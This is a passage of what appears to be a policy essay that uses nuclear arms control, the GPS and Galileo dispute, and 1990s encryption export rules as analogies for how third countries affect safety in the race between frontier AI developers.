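The paper's estimates of power suggest that a country can protect itself without withdrawing completely, because the hegemon's power depends on how close it is to controlling the whole supply. In the paper's formula, the price of an imported input rises more when the hegemon withholds its share if buyers can't easily replace one supplier with another. Using the paper's estimate of how easily they can do this for financial services, losing suppliers that account for 90 per cent of imports makes the remaining bundle about 19 times as expensive, while losing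 80 per cent makes it about 8 times as expensive. For manufactured goods, which are easier to replace, the figures are only about 1.6 and 1.4 times. So a fairly small second source can remove much of the danger when an input is hard to replace.

The economists did not estimate these figures for AI models or chips, and it is unclear how easily a country could replace the models it uses. Software that works with one company's model can often work with another's, which suggests models are more like manufactured goods than financial services. A government that depends on a foreign data centre for its AI would have fewer alternatives.

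### What insulation does to safety

The effect on safety depends on how a country insulates itself. If it builds its own frontier developer, it becomes a third racer, which raises the danger in most of the models above. If it relies on a less capable system of its own, it stays out of the race but stops buying from the leaders, which reduces the influence buyers have on them.

In the customer example, a market worth 3 units could make both leaders play Safe if 83 per cent of it insisted on the test. If insulation shrinks that market to 1.5 units, no share is large enough, and the leaders have less reason to care what other countries think of their safety. If countries move only a tenth of their spending to a second source, the market is still worth 2.7 units and the share needed rises only to 87 per cent. Countries can therefore keep a modest fallback and still have influence. The fallback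 may even help, since a country that can do without a supplier for a while can more easily refuse an unsafe product.

A leader's promise not to cut off its customers could have the same benefit, because it would keep countries in the market, where they can ask for safer products. But the promise would not improve safety if those countries kept buying from whoever was faster.

### Two dominant powers

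Clayton and colleagues assume a single hegemon and leave competition between hegemons to later research. This is a serious limitation for AI, where a country that falls out with one leader may be able to turn to the other. *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) covers that case, though for trade in general. In its model, each country prefers certain policies, such as its own technical standards or regulations, and countries trade more when their policies are similar. A hegemon is a country so large that others gain a lot by adopting its policies.

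When there is one hegemon, smaller countries tend to adopt its policies, and each one that does gives the others another reason to follow. If a second hegemon rises but accepts the first one's policies, other countries can align with both. Once the second is large enough, it may prefer its own policies. Then no country can align with both, and the trading system may break into blocs.

The model also includes a hegemon that refuses to trade with countries that do not adopt its policies. This is worthwhile only for a medium-sized hegemon, because a small one would attract too few followers and a very large one does not need threats. The researchers used 77,000 international treaties signed between 1800 and 2020 as a sign of alignment, and found that in recent decades much of the world had shifted its treaty-making from the United States towards China.

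Applied to AI, the model suggests that hedging is easy while the two leaders have compatible rules and becomes difficult when their rules diverge. If both leaders accepted similar safety tests, a country could require the test and still buy from either. If passing one leader's test meant failing the other's, the country could set a standard only by choosing a side. It would then buy from that side regardless of which leader was more careful, so in the customer example its purchases would not change the leaders' incentives.

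## Nuclear weapons: third countries in the US-Soviet arms race

The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union is the best-known race between two leaders. Each built and tested weapons for fear that the other would get ahead, although both would have been safer with fewer. Restraint here means giving up tests, weapons or transfers to lower the risk of war or fallout. It corresponds to safety investment in models of the AI race.

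In this two-superpower picture, other countries could either shelter under one side's protection or stay outside and not matter. *The Nuclear Club*, Hunt's history of nuclear diplomacy up to 1970, recounts how an Indian journalist in Washington described the world in much this way in 1968. He divided it into a nuclear club, the allies it sheltered, and countries that nobody had promised to protect.

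The two-player picture of the arms race was right about military power, since no other country's arsenal came close to those of the superpowers. But Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and even countries without the bomb affected what the superpowers tested and agreed to.

### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test's planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, was 14 miles outside the US Navy's declared danger area, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout contaminated all 23 crew members, and the test became world news when they reached port two weeks later. One of them died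 in September. Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to end the tests, and in January 1955 the United States paid Japan 2 million dollars for its losses.

On 2 April 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, proposed a "standstill" on nuclear test explosions, even if a halt to making and stockpiling nuclear weapons had to wait. He also urged states without the bomb to speak up, because he thought informed world opinion was the most effective way to get results (House of the People, *Parliamentary Debates*, 1954).

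The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a halt to testing within weeks. They reasoned like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could wipe out that lead by breaking the agreement. President Eisenhower worried more about his country's reputation. By 1958, according to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, his secretary of state was warning him that the political losses from further tests would outweigh "the slight military gains". World opinion had lowered the payoff from playing Fast. The Soviet Union announced a halt that March, and from the autumn the two superpowers and Britain stopped testing for nearly three years.

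The halt ended in September 1961, when Moscow resumed testing during a confrontation over Berlin. Washington followed within weeks. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, count a record 178 tests in 1962. Eight non-aligned countries took part in the test ban talks in Geneva, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. But American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the final text among themselves in Moscow over ten days in July 1963.

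The resulting Partial Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. A complete ban failed over inspections, which the United States wanted in order to tell underground tests from earthquakes. Kennedy would have considered five or six inspections a year on Soviet territory. Moscow had offered two or three, then withdrew the offer. A partial ban avoided the problem because each side could detect tests above ground without inspections.

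The superpowers also had their own reasons to sign the test ban treaty. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, use declassified documents to show that Kennedy wanted above all to hold back China's nuclear programme, while Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb. The American negotiator Averell Harriman concluded in Moscow that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted the treaty mainly to isolate China. His cable saying so, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, is good evidence that superpower interests determined the timing.

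But it also gives third countries a role. Harriman expected the isolation to work because nuclear testing was such an emotional subject in poorer countries. If those countries had not cared, China would have lost little by refusing to sign. Higuchi goes further in *Political Fallout*, arguing that a worldwide struggle over the science of fallout and the acceptability of its risk made it an unacceptable hazard. Third-country pressure probably does more to explain what the treaty banned than why the leaders signed it in 1963.

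The treaty greatly reduced fallout. An American government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States alone. But the arms race continued through underground tests. Kennedy had won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising them aggressive underground testing, and Kimball and Boese think the end of visible fallout weakened public pressure for a full ban. In effect, third countries had set a safety standard that both leaders could meet while still playing Fast. When a group of these countries used the treaty's rules to force a conference in 1991 on banning all tests, the United States made clear that it would block any amendment, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

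### Sweden, West Germany, Japan and France

Sweden belonged to neither alliance, and for two decades it kept the option of a bomb open without deciding to build one. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, describes how the defence research agency and the state nuclear company began working together in 1949 on a civil power programme that could also supply weapons. They chose heavy-water reactors, which run on natural uranium, because Sweden had its own uranium and Washington strictly controlled exports of nuclear materials. By 1955 the agency had concluded that a bomb was feasible and designed a programme to produce 100 tactical weapons.

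Prime Minister Tage Erlander persuaded his divided party to postpone the decision. He argued, among other things, that a Swedish bomb would complicate the superpowers' disarmament talks and encourage other countries to build their own. From 1958 parliament paid only for research on protection against nuclear attack, but the agency went on studying weapon designs and their cost. The Swedes called this policy "freedom of action". Sweden was hedging by paying to keep the option of a bomb, because it could not tell whether it would be safe without one.

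Several things then made the fallback less attractive. Public support for a Swedish bomb fell from 40 per cent in 1957 to 17 per cent in 1965, while opposition rose from 36 to 69 per cent. The armed services worried about the bomb's effect on their other projects. The United States cut the price of enriched uranium, which made light-water reactors cheaper to run than heavy-water ones. Spent fuel from light-water reactors is a poorer source of weapons material, and buyers of American uranium had to promise not to use it for weapons. When Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968, it was still a few years from being able to produce a weapon, according to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter 2010).

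American protection may also have influenced Sweden's decision not to build the bomb. Bergenäs notes that some analysts suspect Sweden agreed to this in return for an American guarantee. In a 1960 document, the US National Security Council did plan to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, but Jonter finds no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government about this. Swedish commanders seem to have concluded anyway that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden.

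In the basic model of Clayton and colleagues, smaller countries insulate themselves from a dominant power. Sweden instead let its own nuclear system decline and came to rely on American fuel and missiles. This may be because Washington wanted only that Sweden stay non-nuclear in return, which most Swedes also wanted by the 1960s.

West Germany and Japan behaved much more as the two-superpower picture implied. The United States began stationing nuclear bombs in West Germany and other NATO countries in 1954, according to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025). In 1968, Hunt writes, President Johnson's government repeated its promises to defend NATO members and Japan against nuclear threats, and made plain that the promises were tied to their not building bombs. Siding with the United States in this way was bandwagoning in the broad sense, although Walt would call it balancing,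 because the threat came from the other superpower. The guarantees favored restraint because they helped to keep two industrial countries out of the race.

Even so, a sheltered ally could affect relations between the leaders. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet with nuclear weapons that West Germany and other allies would help to run. American officials thought it would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, but the Soviet government saw it as a way of giving West Germany nuclear weapons. West Germany thus became one of the main sources of enmity between the United States and the Soviet Union, even though it had no nuclear weapons.

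France belonged to NATO but still built its own nuclear force. It refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974. It also did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, although it promised to behave as if it had. French diplomats argued that countries would not be secure without nuclear disarmament. A model with only two superpowers leaves out a country like France, which could have relied on American protection but chose to join the arms race.

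France and China had brought the number of racers to five by 1964. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if no team knows its own capability or its rivals', five teams run the same risk as two only when enmity is 60 per cent lower. But the model keeps enmity fixed, and in this case the newcomers changed it. The prospect of more nuclear states threatened both Washington and Moscow, which gave them something to agree on.

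### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the 1950s, both superpowers gave up nuclear secrecy and shared the technology with allies, partly to keep their loyalty, according to *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). Competition for third countries therefore made them less restrained at first. Soon afterwards, the two worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that civil material does not go into weapons.

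By the 1960s nuclear technology was spreading quickly. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By one estimate, the world's power reactors would produce enough plutonium for 15 to 20 bombs a day by 1985. Countries without the bomb were the first to press for a treaty solely on the spread of nuclear weapons. Ireland raised the issue at the UN in 1958, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for an agreement. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, also credits Swedish initiatives at the UN with helping to prepare for such a treaty.

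Disagreement between the superpowers then delayed the treaty. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* calls the Multilateral Force the main obstacle for three years. Moscow would not sign while Washington kept open the option of sharing control of its weapons with West Germany. In late 1966 the two governments settled the core provisions in private talks. Alberque (2017) finds that they jointly worded the ban on transferring nuclear weapons so that American bombs under American control could stay on allied territory. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, treats this understanding over West Germany as the step that opened the way to the treaty.

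Their joint draft went through several rounds of amendments, mostly to meet the concerns of countries without the bomb. The final text, printed in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, combines these obligations, which several proposals for AI would adapt:

- **Weapons (Articles I and II).** States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may not pass such weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire them.
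- **Inspections (Article III).** Non-nuclear members accept IAEA safeguards on all their civil nuclear material.
- **Civil technology (Article IV).** All members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for it.
- **Disarmament (Article VI).** All members undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline.

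Many non-nuclear states feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, since the nuclear powers did not have to accept them. In response, the United States offered in December 1967 to open its own civil facilities to inspection, and Britain followed. West Germany, Italy and their partners in Euratom, the European nuclear agency, won the right to negotiate inspections as a group. Inspections also gave a country with a stronger neighbour some assurance that the neighbour was not building a bomb. Hunt thinks this appealed to many small states, which had no prospect of a bomb themselves and wanted to prevent a regional race.

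The non-nuclear states did less well on their other demands. They asked for security guarantees and received a Security Council resolution, backed by American, British and Soviet declarations, that promised action if a nuclear power attacked or threatened them. Mexico pressed for amendments at the General Assembly, and American efforts to head them off partly failed, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. Italy complained of second-class status. India, whose delegate had said in 1967 that it could not accept "atomic apartheid" in peaceful technology, never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

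The Non-Proliferation Treaty made agreed limits between the United States and the Soviet Union more valuable. If dozens of other countries could build bombs, a superpower would gain much less safety from holding back. Lawrence Weiler, a former American arms control official, told the Arms Control Association that Moscow would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until Germany's nuclear future was settled. On 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature, President Johnson announced that such talks would begin. They led in 1972 to the first agreements limiting strategic weapons, although the world's total number of nuclear warheads kept rising until the 1980s.

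### Was it the superpowers' treaty?

Many historians would object that the superpowers arranged all this between themselves while other countries looked on. In the 1960s, China's prime minister, Zhou Enlai, accused the nonproliferation treaty's three sponsors of plotting to turn other countries into protectorates. The order of events supports a milder version of his charge. The treaty stalled while the superpowers disagreed about West Germany and moved forward once they agreed, and both kept their weapons. The deal over testing was similar. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) includes documents showing that the two governments had an informal understanding not to accuse each other in public of breaking the test ban.

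Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) argues that nuclear weapons stop spreading only if the superpowers act like a cartel and together coerce the states that resist. It says the superpowers colluded because they had seen proliferation disrupt their alliances. In a discussion organised by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, Leopoldo Nuti objects that the paper gives too much weight to France and to the split between Moscow and Beijing. He thinks Soviet worries about West Germany and the growing equality of the two arsenals mattered more.

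But Coe and Vaynman also argue that the superpowers were able to coerce a few states only because most others complied willingly in return for the treaty's benefits. Hunt reaches a similar conclusion from the archives. A Wilson Center summary of one of Hunt's talks describes Soviet cooperation as necessary but not enough. The treaty also needed America's allies and the newly independent states, which together with Latin America held most of the votes in the General Assembly.

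Superpower interest therefore explains who wrote the treaty and when, but third countries decided whether it would work. A two-player model would miss this, because the superpowers were cooperating on the behaviour of other countries. Hunt counts a net increase of only four nuclear-armed states since 1968, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Some of that restraint might have happened without a treaty, as the Swedish debate suggests. Earlier studies found that the treaty had little effect, but Coe and Vaynman conclude that it reduced proliferation substantially.

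### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Safeguards track nuclear material, so they do little to stop someone from copying drawings. The most damaging leak of the period came from a civil project in the Netherlands, a NATO country with no nuclear weapons of its own.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm, in May 1972. FDO worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriched uranium in centrifuges. These are tubes that spin fast enough to separate uranium's isotopes. Lightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be made into bombs.

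According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Khan visited Urenco's plant at Almelo within a week, although he had no clearance for it. Security was relaxed, and the centrifuge building even had a snack shop, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. In May 1974 India carried out its first nuclear test, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Later that year the Dutch partner gave him documents on two advanced German centrifuges to translate, and he had 16 days alone with them.

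A. Q. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers. Laufer considers the suppliers more important than the technology, and Pakistan later bought many of its centrifuge parts from them. Khan's plant at Kahuta first enriched uranium in April 1978, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

From the 1980s Khan ordered more parts than Pakistan needed and supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and, reportedly, North Korea. Libya alone is thought to have paid more than $100 million. Khan's network placed each step where controls were weak. A Malaysian company signed a $13 million contract for 25,000 components, and front companies in Dubai arranged delivery. The Malaysian company's representatives later said they believed the components were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 a ship bound for Libya turned out to be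 carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported that inspectors had traced equipment in Iran and Libya to Urenco's designs.

Washington knew about Khan early and put its rivalry with Moscow first. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep watching him, according to Laufer. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, gave a similar account on Dutch radio, Dawn reported. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of the Kahuta plant. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan as an ally and imposed no meaningful sanctions.

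The two-player model holds up well in this respect, because a leader neglected an agreed limit when it got in the way of the contest. But the model cannot explain how Pakistan got centrifuge technology, which neither superpower supplied. The designs came from one third country's civil industry, Pakistan built a bomb programme on them, and companies in several other countries helped to pass the technology on. The number of nuclear states rose. A country gives up the bomb partly because it expects its neighbours to do the same, so every secret programme made the treaty less valuable to the states that kept to it.

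## Satellite navigation: why Europe built its own system despite a US alliance

Satellite navigation grew out of the same arms race. A submarine has to know its position to aim a missile accurately. According to Beidleman's *GPS versus Galileo* (2006), a study by a US Air Force officer, American researchers found a solution after tracking Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, by shifts in its radio frequency. The US Navy reversed the method and launched satellites that submarines could use to work out their position.

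The Global Positioning System (GPS) followed, with its first satellite in 1978 and worldwide coverage in 1995, according to *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson, 2017). The Soviet Union launched the first satellite of its own system, GLONASS, in 1982, mainly to guide bombers and missiles. In both systems, a receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites, converts the times into distances and calculates its position.

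In a model with two superpowers, each ally would navigate by its protector's satellites. Western Europe did this for free, then decided to spend 3.6 billion euros on its own system, Galileo.

### The degraded signal

The United States has offered civilians a free GPS signal since 1983. For years, under a policy called selective availability, it deliberately made that signal less accurate, with errors of about 100 metres, so that its own forces would benefit more from GPS than anyone else. President Clinton promised in 1996 to end the policy by 2006 and ended it in May 2000, and the error fell to between 10 and 20 metres.

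In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000), the president said that threat assessments had found that ending the degradation would have minimal impact on national security, and that the United States had shown it could deny GPS signals region by region. A White House (2000) briefing the same day repeated that the government could block GPS regionally. The United States thus stopped degrading the signal for everyone partly because it could now block it in a single area.

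*Galileo and GPS* (Lewis 2004), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes the early end of signal degradation largely to a fear that it gave other countries a reason to build their own systems. Galileo probably brought the date forward but did not cause the decision, since Clinton made his promise almost three years before the European Commission proposed Galileo. In 2007 the US government decided to buy its next satellites, GPS III, without the degrading feature, according to its page *Selective Availability*. It kept the ability to deny service regionally.

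### Why Europe paid for a second system

The European Commission proposed Galileo in February 1999 as a system independent of GPS but fully able to work with it, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2004)640* (2004). Beidleman finds that Europe wanted better performance, independence and a larger share of a growing market.

Europe's complaint about GPS performance was mostly about reliability. In 2000, satellite faults left parts of Oklahoma, Kansas and Nebraska without a navigation signal for 18 minutes. GPS did not warn civilian users quickly when something went wrong, and the United States offered them no guarantees. European rules on safe transport called for a guarantee with legal liability, and Galileo's designers planned to offer one to paying customers.

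European governments wanted independence because they expected to use satellite navigation for transport, farming and fisheries policy, and wanted control over the system they used. They had first hoped for an international civilian system under the United Nations, but the United States would not give up control of GPS and had no interest in running another system. A Commission spokesman compared GPS to a parent's car, saying that "there will come a day when it's not available." After the Kosovo war of 1999, several governments also concluded that a European defence policy needed its own satellite navigation.

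Europe had some reason to expect an ally to attach conditions to its help. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a European communications satellite, only after Europe accepted that it would not compete for commercial traffic with Intelsat, a US-dominated international organisation. Europe responded by building its own rocket, Ariane, which had nearly half of the world's commercial launch market by the early 2000s.

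Americans found the European explanation hard to believe. Lewis writes that there was no chance of a GPS shutdown for Europe, and that many in Washington therefore suspected a commercial motive or a wish to gain some control over American military operations. The record supported the American view. The U.S. State Department's *Media Note Explains U.S. Position on GPS-Galileo* (2002) pointed out that civilian service had continued without interruption through the Gulf War and the conflicts in Kosovo and Afghanistan.

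But a good record was not a guarantee, and Europe had no say in whether the policy would change. This lack of control seems to have mattered more than accuracy, because Europe funded Galileo nearly two years after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal. Better American promises might not have been enough either, and Lewis doubts that even a share in running GPS would have satisfied Europe's political wish for independence.

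The theory that states insulate themselves from a dominant power therefore only partly explains Galileo. Europe built a fallback in case its ally, the United States, cut off access to GPS, but it also wanted prestige and a share of the market. Europe kept using GPS and designed Galileo to work alongside it, so its approach was a case of hedging.

### The American objections of 2001 and 2002

In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers about Galileo's radio frequencies. Galileo's planned encrypted signal for governments, the Public Regulated Service, would use the same frequencies as the M-code, a new American military signal. An American commander who wanted to deny Galileo to an enemy would have had to jam American forces' own signal too. Beidleman thinks the overlap could have forced the United States to include Europe in decisions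 about jamming.

Wolfowitz wrote to the defence ministers asking them to pass his concerns on to their transport ministers before a meeting on 7 December, according to SpaceDaily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts*. Dombey (2001) reported in the Financial Times that six countries at that meeting, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, opposed releasing 450 million euros for Galileo's development. The Commission called the letter an "unjustified US action" in a reply reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*.

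In March 2002 the State Department said publicly that it saw "no compelling need" for Galileo. It also objected that Europe might require people to use Galileo, which would shut out American manufacturers. On 26 March the European transport ministers approved the funding anyway. This brought the development budget to 1.1 billion euros, including 100 million already authorised and 550 million from the European Space Agency, according to RFE/RL (2002).

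The countries that changed their minds had mainly been worried about money. Germany agreed once the extra costs were set to come from transport and research budgets, and Britain accepted a compromise on when private companies could join, according to European Sources Online. In July 2002, a British defence minister told Parliament that no European country had approached his department about Galileo's military implications (Hansard, 2002). Lewis thinks the appeal to defence ministers may have backfired, since most of them have much less influence over civilian policy than the Pentagon does.

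Britain insisted that public statements stress civilian uses and saw no need for the encrypted signal, while France had threatened to withdraw its support unless the system included it. A model that treated Europe as one cautious ally would leave out France's push for independence from Washington, which France had earlier pursued by building its own nuclear force.

### China joins, and Washington compromises

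Europe also looked for partners elsewhere. In 2003 China pledged 200 million euros to Galileo. It also offered diplomatic help and a future market of about 100 million mobile phone users. Beidleman quotes a European official who expected China to support Europe's position on frequencies at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency where countries negotiate them. American officials feared that China would gain access to the encrypted signal. Lewis expected little direct transfer of technology, but warned that China had sped up its space programme before by learning from foreign partnerships.

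Lewis writes that the United States recognised in 2003 that it could not stop Galileo. It then suggested making Galileo a subsystem of GPS, and finally accepted an independent one. The two sides signed an agreement on 26 June 2004. Its text, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2011), includes these terms:

- Europe uses a signal structure for its encrypted service that meets agreed security criteria, which keeps it apart from the M-code.
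- Galileo and future GPS satellites transmit a common civilian signal, so that one receiver can easily use both.
- Each side consults the other before it makes the use of any civilian system compulsory.
- Neither side unduly disrupts civilian signals, but this promise does not apply locally in areas of military operations. Either side may also restrict access to its open service for reasons of national security.

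The United States gave up hoping that the world would adopt GPS as its single standard. To make Galileo less attractive, it had decided in September 2000 to add new civilian and military signals to 12 satellites, which according to Beidleman brought modernisation forward by about eight years. In the 2004 agreement it protected its military signal and kept its ability to deny service regionally, so it gave up little militarily. Europe ended up in a stronger position than a US promise would have given it, because it would now have a working alternative. The agreement entered into force only on 12 December 2011, according to the Irish Treaty Series' *Agreement on the Promotion, Provision and Use of Galileo and GPS* (2012).

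### China's exclusion and the growth of BeiDou

The trade paper SpaceNews reported that by 2006 the Europeans had decided to close the encrypted service to governments outside Europe, although China and India had asked to use it. In the same period, Chinese officials told Europe that they would expand BeiDou, their regional system of three satellites, into a global one. Another SpaceNews article suggested that China might feel jilted, because Europe had by then secured its frequencies and no longer needed Chinese support. Shen Dingli, a security expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told The Christian Science Monitor in 2009, "We felt that we were not treated equally" (*China asserts itself in GPS turf war*).

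China then created the same problem for Europe that Europe had created for the United States. It chose to have BeiDou use the frequencies of Galileo's encrypted service. Both systems would still work, but neither side could jam the other's signal without disabling its own. Europe tried to persuade China to move to other frequencies but failed, according to SpaceNews. China had no legal duty to move.

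Galileo's contribution to BeiDou was probably modest. SpaceNews reported that China spent almost all of its 200 million euros at home, on ground installations for Galileo and on its own navigation industry. That gave Chinese companies experience and equipment. But Wilson dates the start of BeiDou to 1994, and finds that the Chinese military had worried about depending on a foreign system since at least the mid-1980s. A retired general said the army lost track of some of its missiles during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996 because of an unexpected GPS disruption, and called it "an unforgettable humiliation". So China would very likely have built BeiDou without Galileo, though perhaps more slowly.

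China's BeiDou overtook Galileo. Wilson reports that China spent 2.57 billion dollars on BeiDou from 1994 to 2012 and planned to spend another 6.4 to 8 billion by 2020. Payload's *GPS Faces Growing Competition from China's BeiDou* reports that an American government advisory board described GPS as "substantially inferior" to BeiDou in 2023, and counts 23 working Galileo satellites out of a planned 24 plus spares. Denying GPS in a region has also become less useful to the United States, because Chinese forces can now guide their weapons with BeiDou.

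### What happened to safety

Galileo did not itself make anyone less careful. A badly built navigation satellite mainly harms the people who rely on it, so a third system did not add a shared danger like the one in the race models. Galileo may have improved safety slightly. Its planners promised quick warnings of faults, the United States planned the same for GPS III, and most civilian receivers can use another system if one fails.

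The closest thing to a loss of restraint was the possible spread of guided weapons. Beidleman feared that France would sell Galileo-guided arms to countries that could not buy GPS-guided ones, and that partners outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement to limit the spread of missiles, would gain useful knowledge. These were predictions from 2004, and BeiDou provides better evidence than Galileo of how guided weapons spread. The Galileo case is therefore evidence about trust between allies, but it offers little evidence on whether an extra AI developer would cut its safety investment.

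### Could a country copy frontier AI in the same way?

Satellite navigation changed fairly slowly because the United States replaced GPS satellites only when they failed, which kept old technology in orbit and gave latecomers time to catch up. Galileo's builders planned to start service in 2008, postponed it to 2012, and still had an incomplete system in the 2020s. Galileo was nevertheless useful when it arrived because receivers combine signals from several systems.

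A frontier AI developer would not have the time that Galileo had. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of the leading edge multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. If that continued, a four-year delay, like Galileo's first, would multiply the cost of catching up by 16 to 150. A model that arrived four years late would also be of little use beside the leaders' newer ones, except as a fallback.

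The US government runs GPS and can make promises about it, but an AI customer depends on both a company and the government that regulates it, as the June 2026 withdrawal of American models from foreign users showed. However, AI companies earn money from foreign customers and so have a reason to keep them, whereas the US Air Force earns nothing from a free signal. Europe also found it hard to finance a duplicate system privately. It wanted a company to run Galileo and recover its costs by selling services, but negotiations failed in 2007 and governments took over the whole project, according to a European presentation published by UNOOSA, the UN's space office.

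Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace, but can control the data and the machines on which they run AI. They also suggest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as a fallback. Chinese companies now lead in releasing these, so an American ally that wanted a fallback quickly would probably start with a Chinese model and depend on China for the next version.

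## Encryption in the 1990s: how work moved abroad to avoid US export rules

Encryption software scrambles data so that only the intended reader can understand it. In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption from its adversaries through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods abroad, but programmers and companies in other countries wrote and sold it themselves. Encryption software was far easier to copy than GPS, which took Europe billions of euros and well over a decade.

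### What the rules restricted

An encryption program scrambles data with a key, a string of bits (ones and zeros). If the program is well designed, an eavesdropper has to try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. A personal computer in 1992 could try them all in a month or so, according to Diffie and Landau (2005), *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 5,500 years.

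American law classed encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a State Department licence that named the final customer, which was awkward for software companies that sold through resellers and did not know their final customers. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to lighter export rules for mass-market software that used one of two approved encryption methods and keys of no more than 40 bits. Banks and foreign branches of American companies could get stronger products.

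After discussions with senior officials, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that these rules were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products (*Export Controls*, 1996). Intelligence officials accepted that interception would become harder in the long run.

The United States was trying to withhold encryption technology, not to win a race to develop it. But as in two-player race models, the policy relied on an assumption about third countries, in this case that those able to make strong encryption would restrict it too. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) still argued that the controls could be very effective because few countries could make highly sophisticated products, and those few generally shared American security concerns.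 Clinton's executive order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) had applied the controls "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources.

### Software from Canada, Germany and Russia

The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, ran their project from Calgary, Canada. Canada's export rules resembled the American ones but exempted "public domain" software, as the programmer Henry Spencer explained on a Linux mailing list. The code still had to come from outside the United States, because American encryption could enter Canada without a licence only if nobody re-exported it (Bertrand (1999)). Keromytis (1999), in *Cryptography in OpenBSD*, states that everyone who worked on the project's cryptography did so outside countries with restrictive laws.

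OpenBSD's developers wrote on their website that they included encryption "because we can", and asked non-American cryptographers to help. In 1997 OpenBSD became the first operating system to include IPsec, which encrypts traffic between computers on the internet. FreeS/WAN, which added IPsec to Linux, also avoided the American rules by using code from outside the United States.

Sun Microsystems, a large American computer company, tried something similar. In May 1997 it announced that it would sell a 128-bit encryption product that Elvis+, a Moscow company, had developed from a protocol Sun had published. But the law firm Steptoe told clients in *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed* that the plan might be in serious trouble. The American government could probably put more pressure on Sun than on volunteers in Calgary.

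Foreign companies also made money from the export rules. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks a small program that ran in a customer's web browser and encrypted the connection with a 128-bit key, even if the browser's own encryption was weaker (Brokat). By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a US presidential advisory committee. Encryption made up 10 per cent or less of its revenue by then, but the export rules had helped it enter a market where it went on to sell other products.

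### The 1999 survey of foreign products

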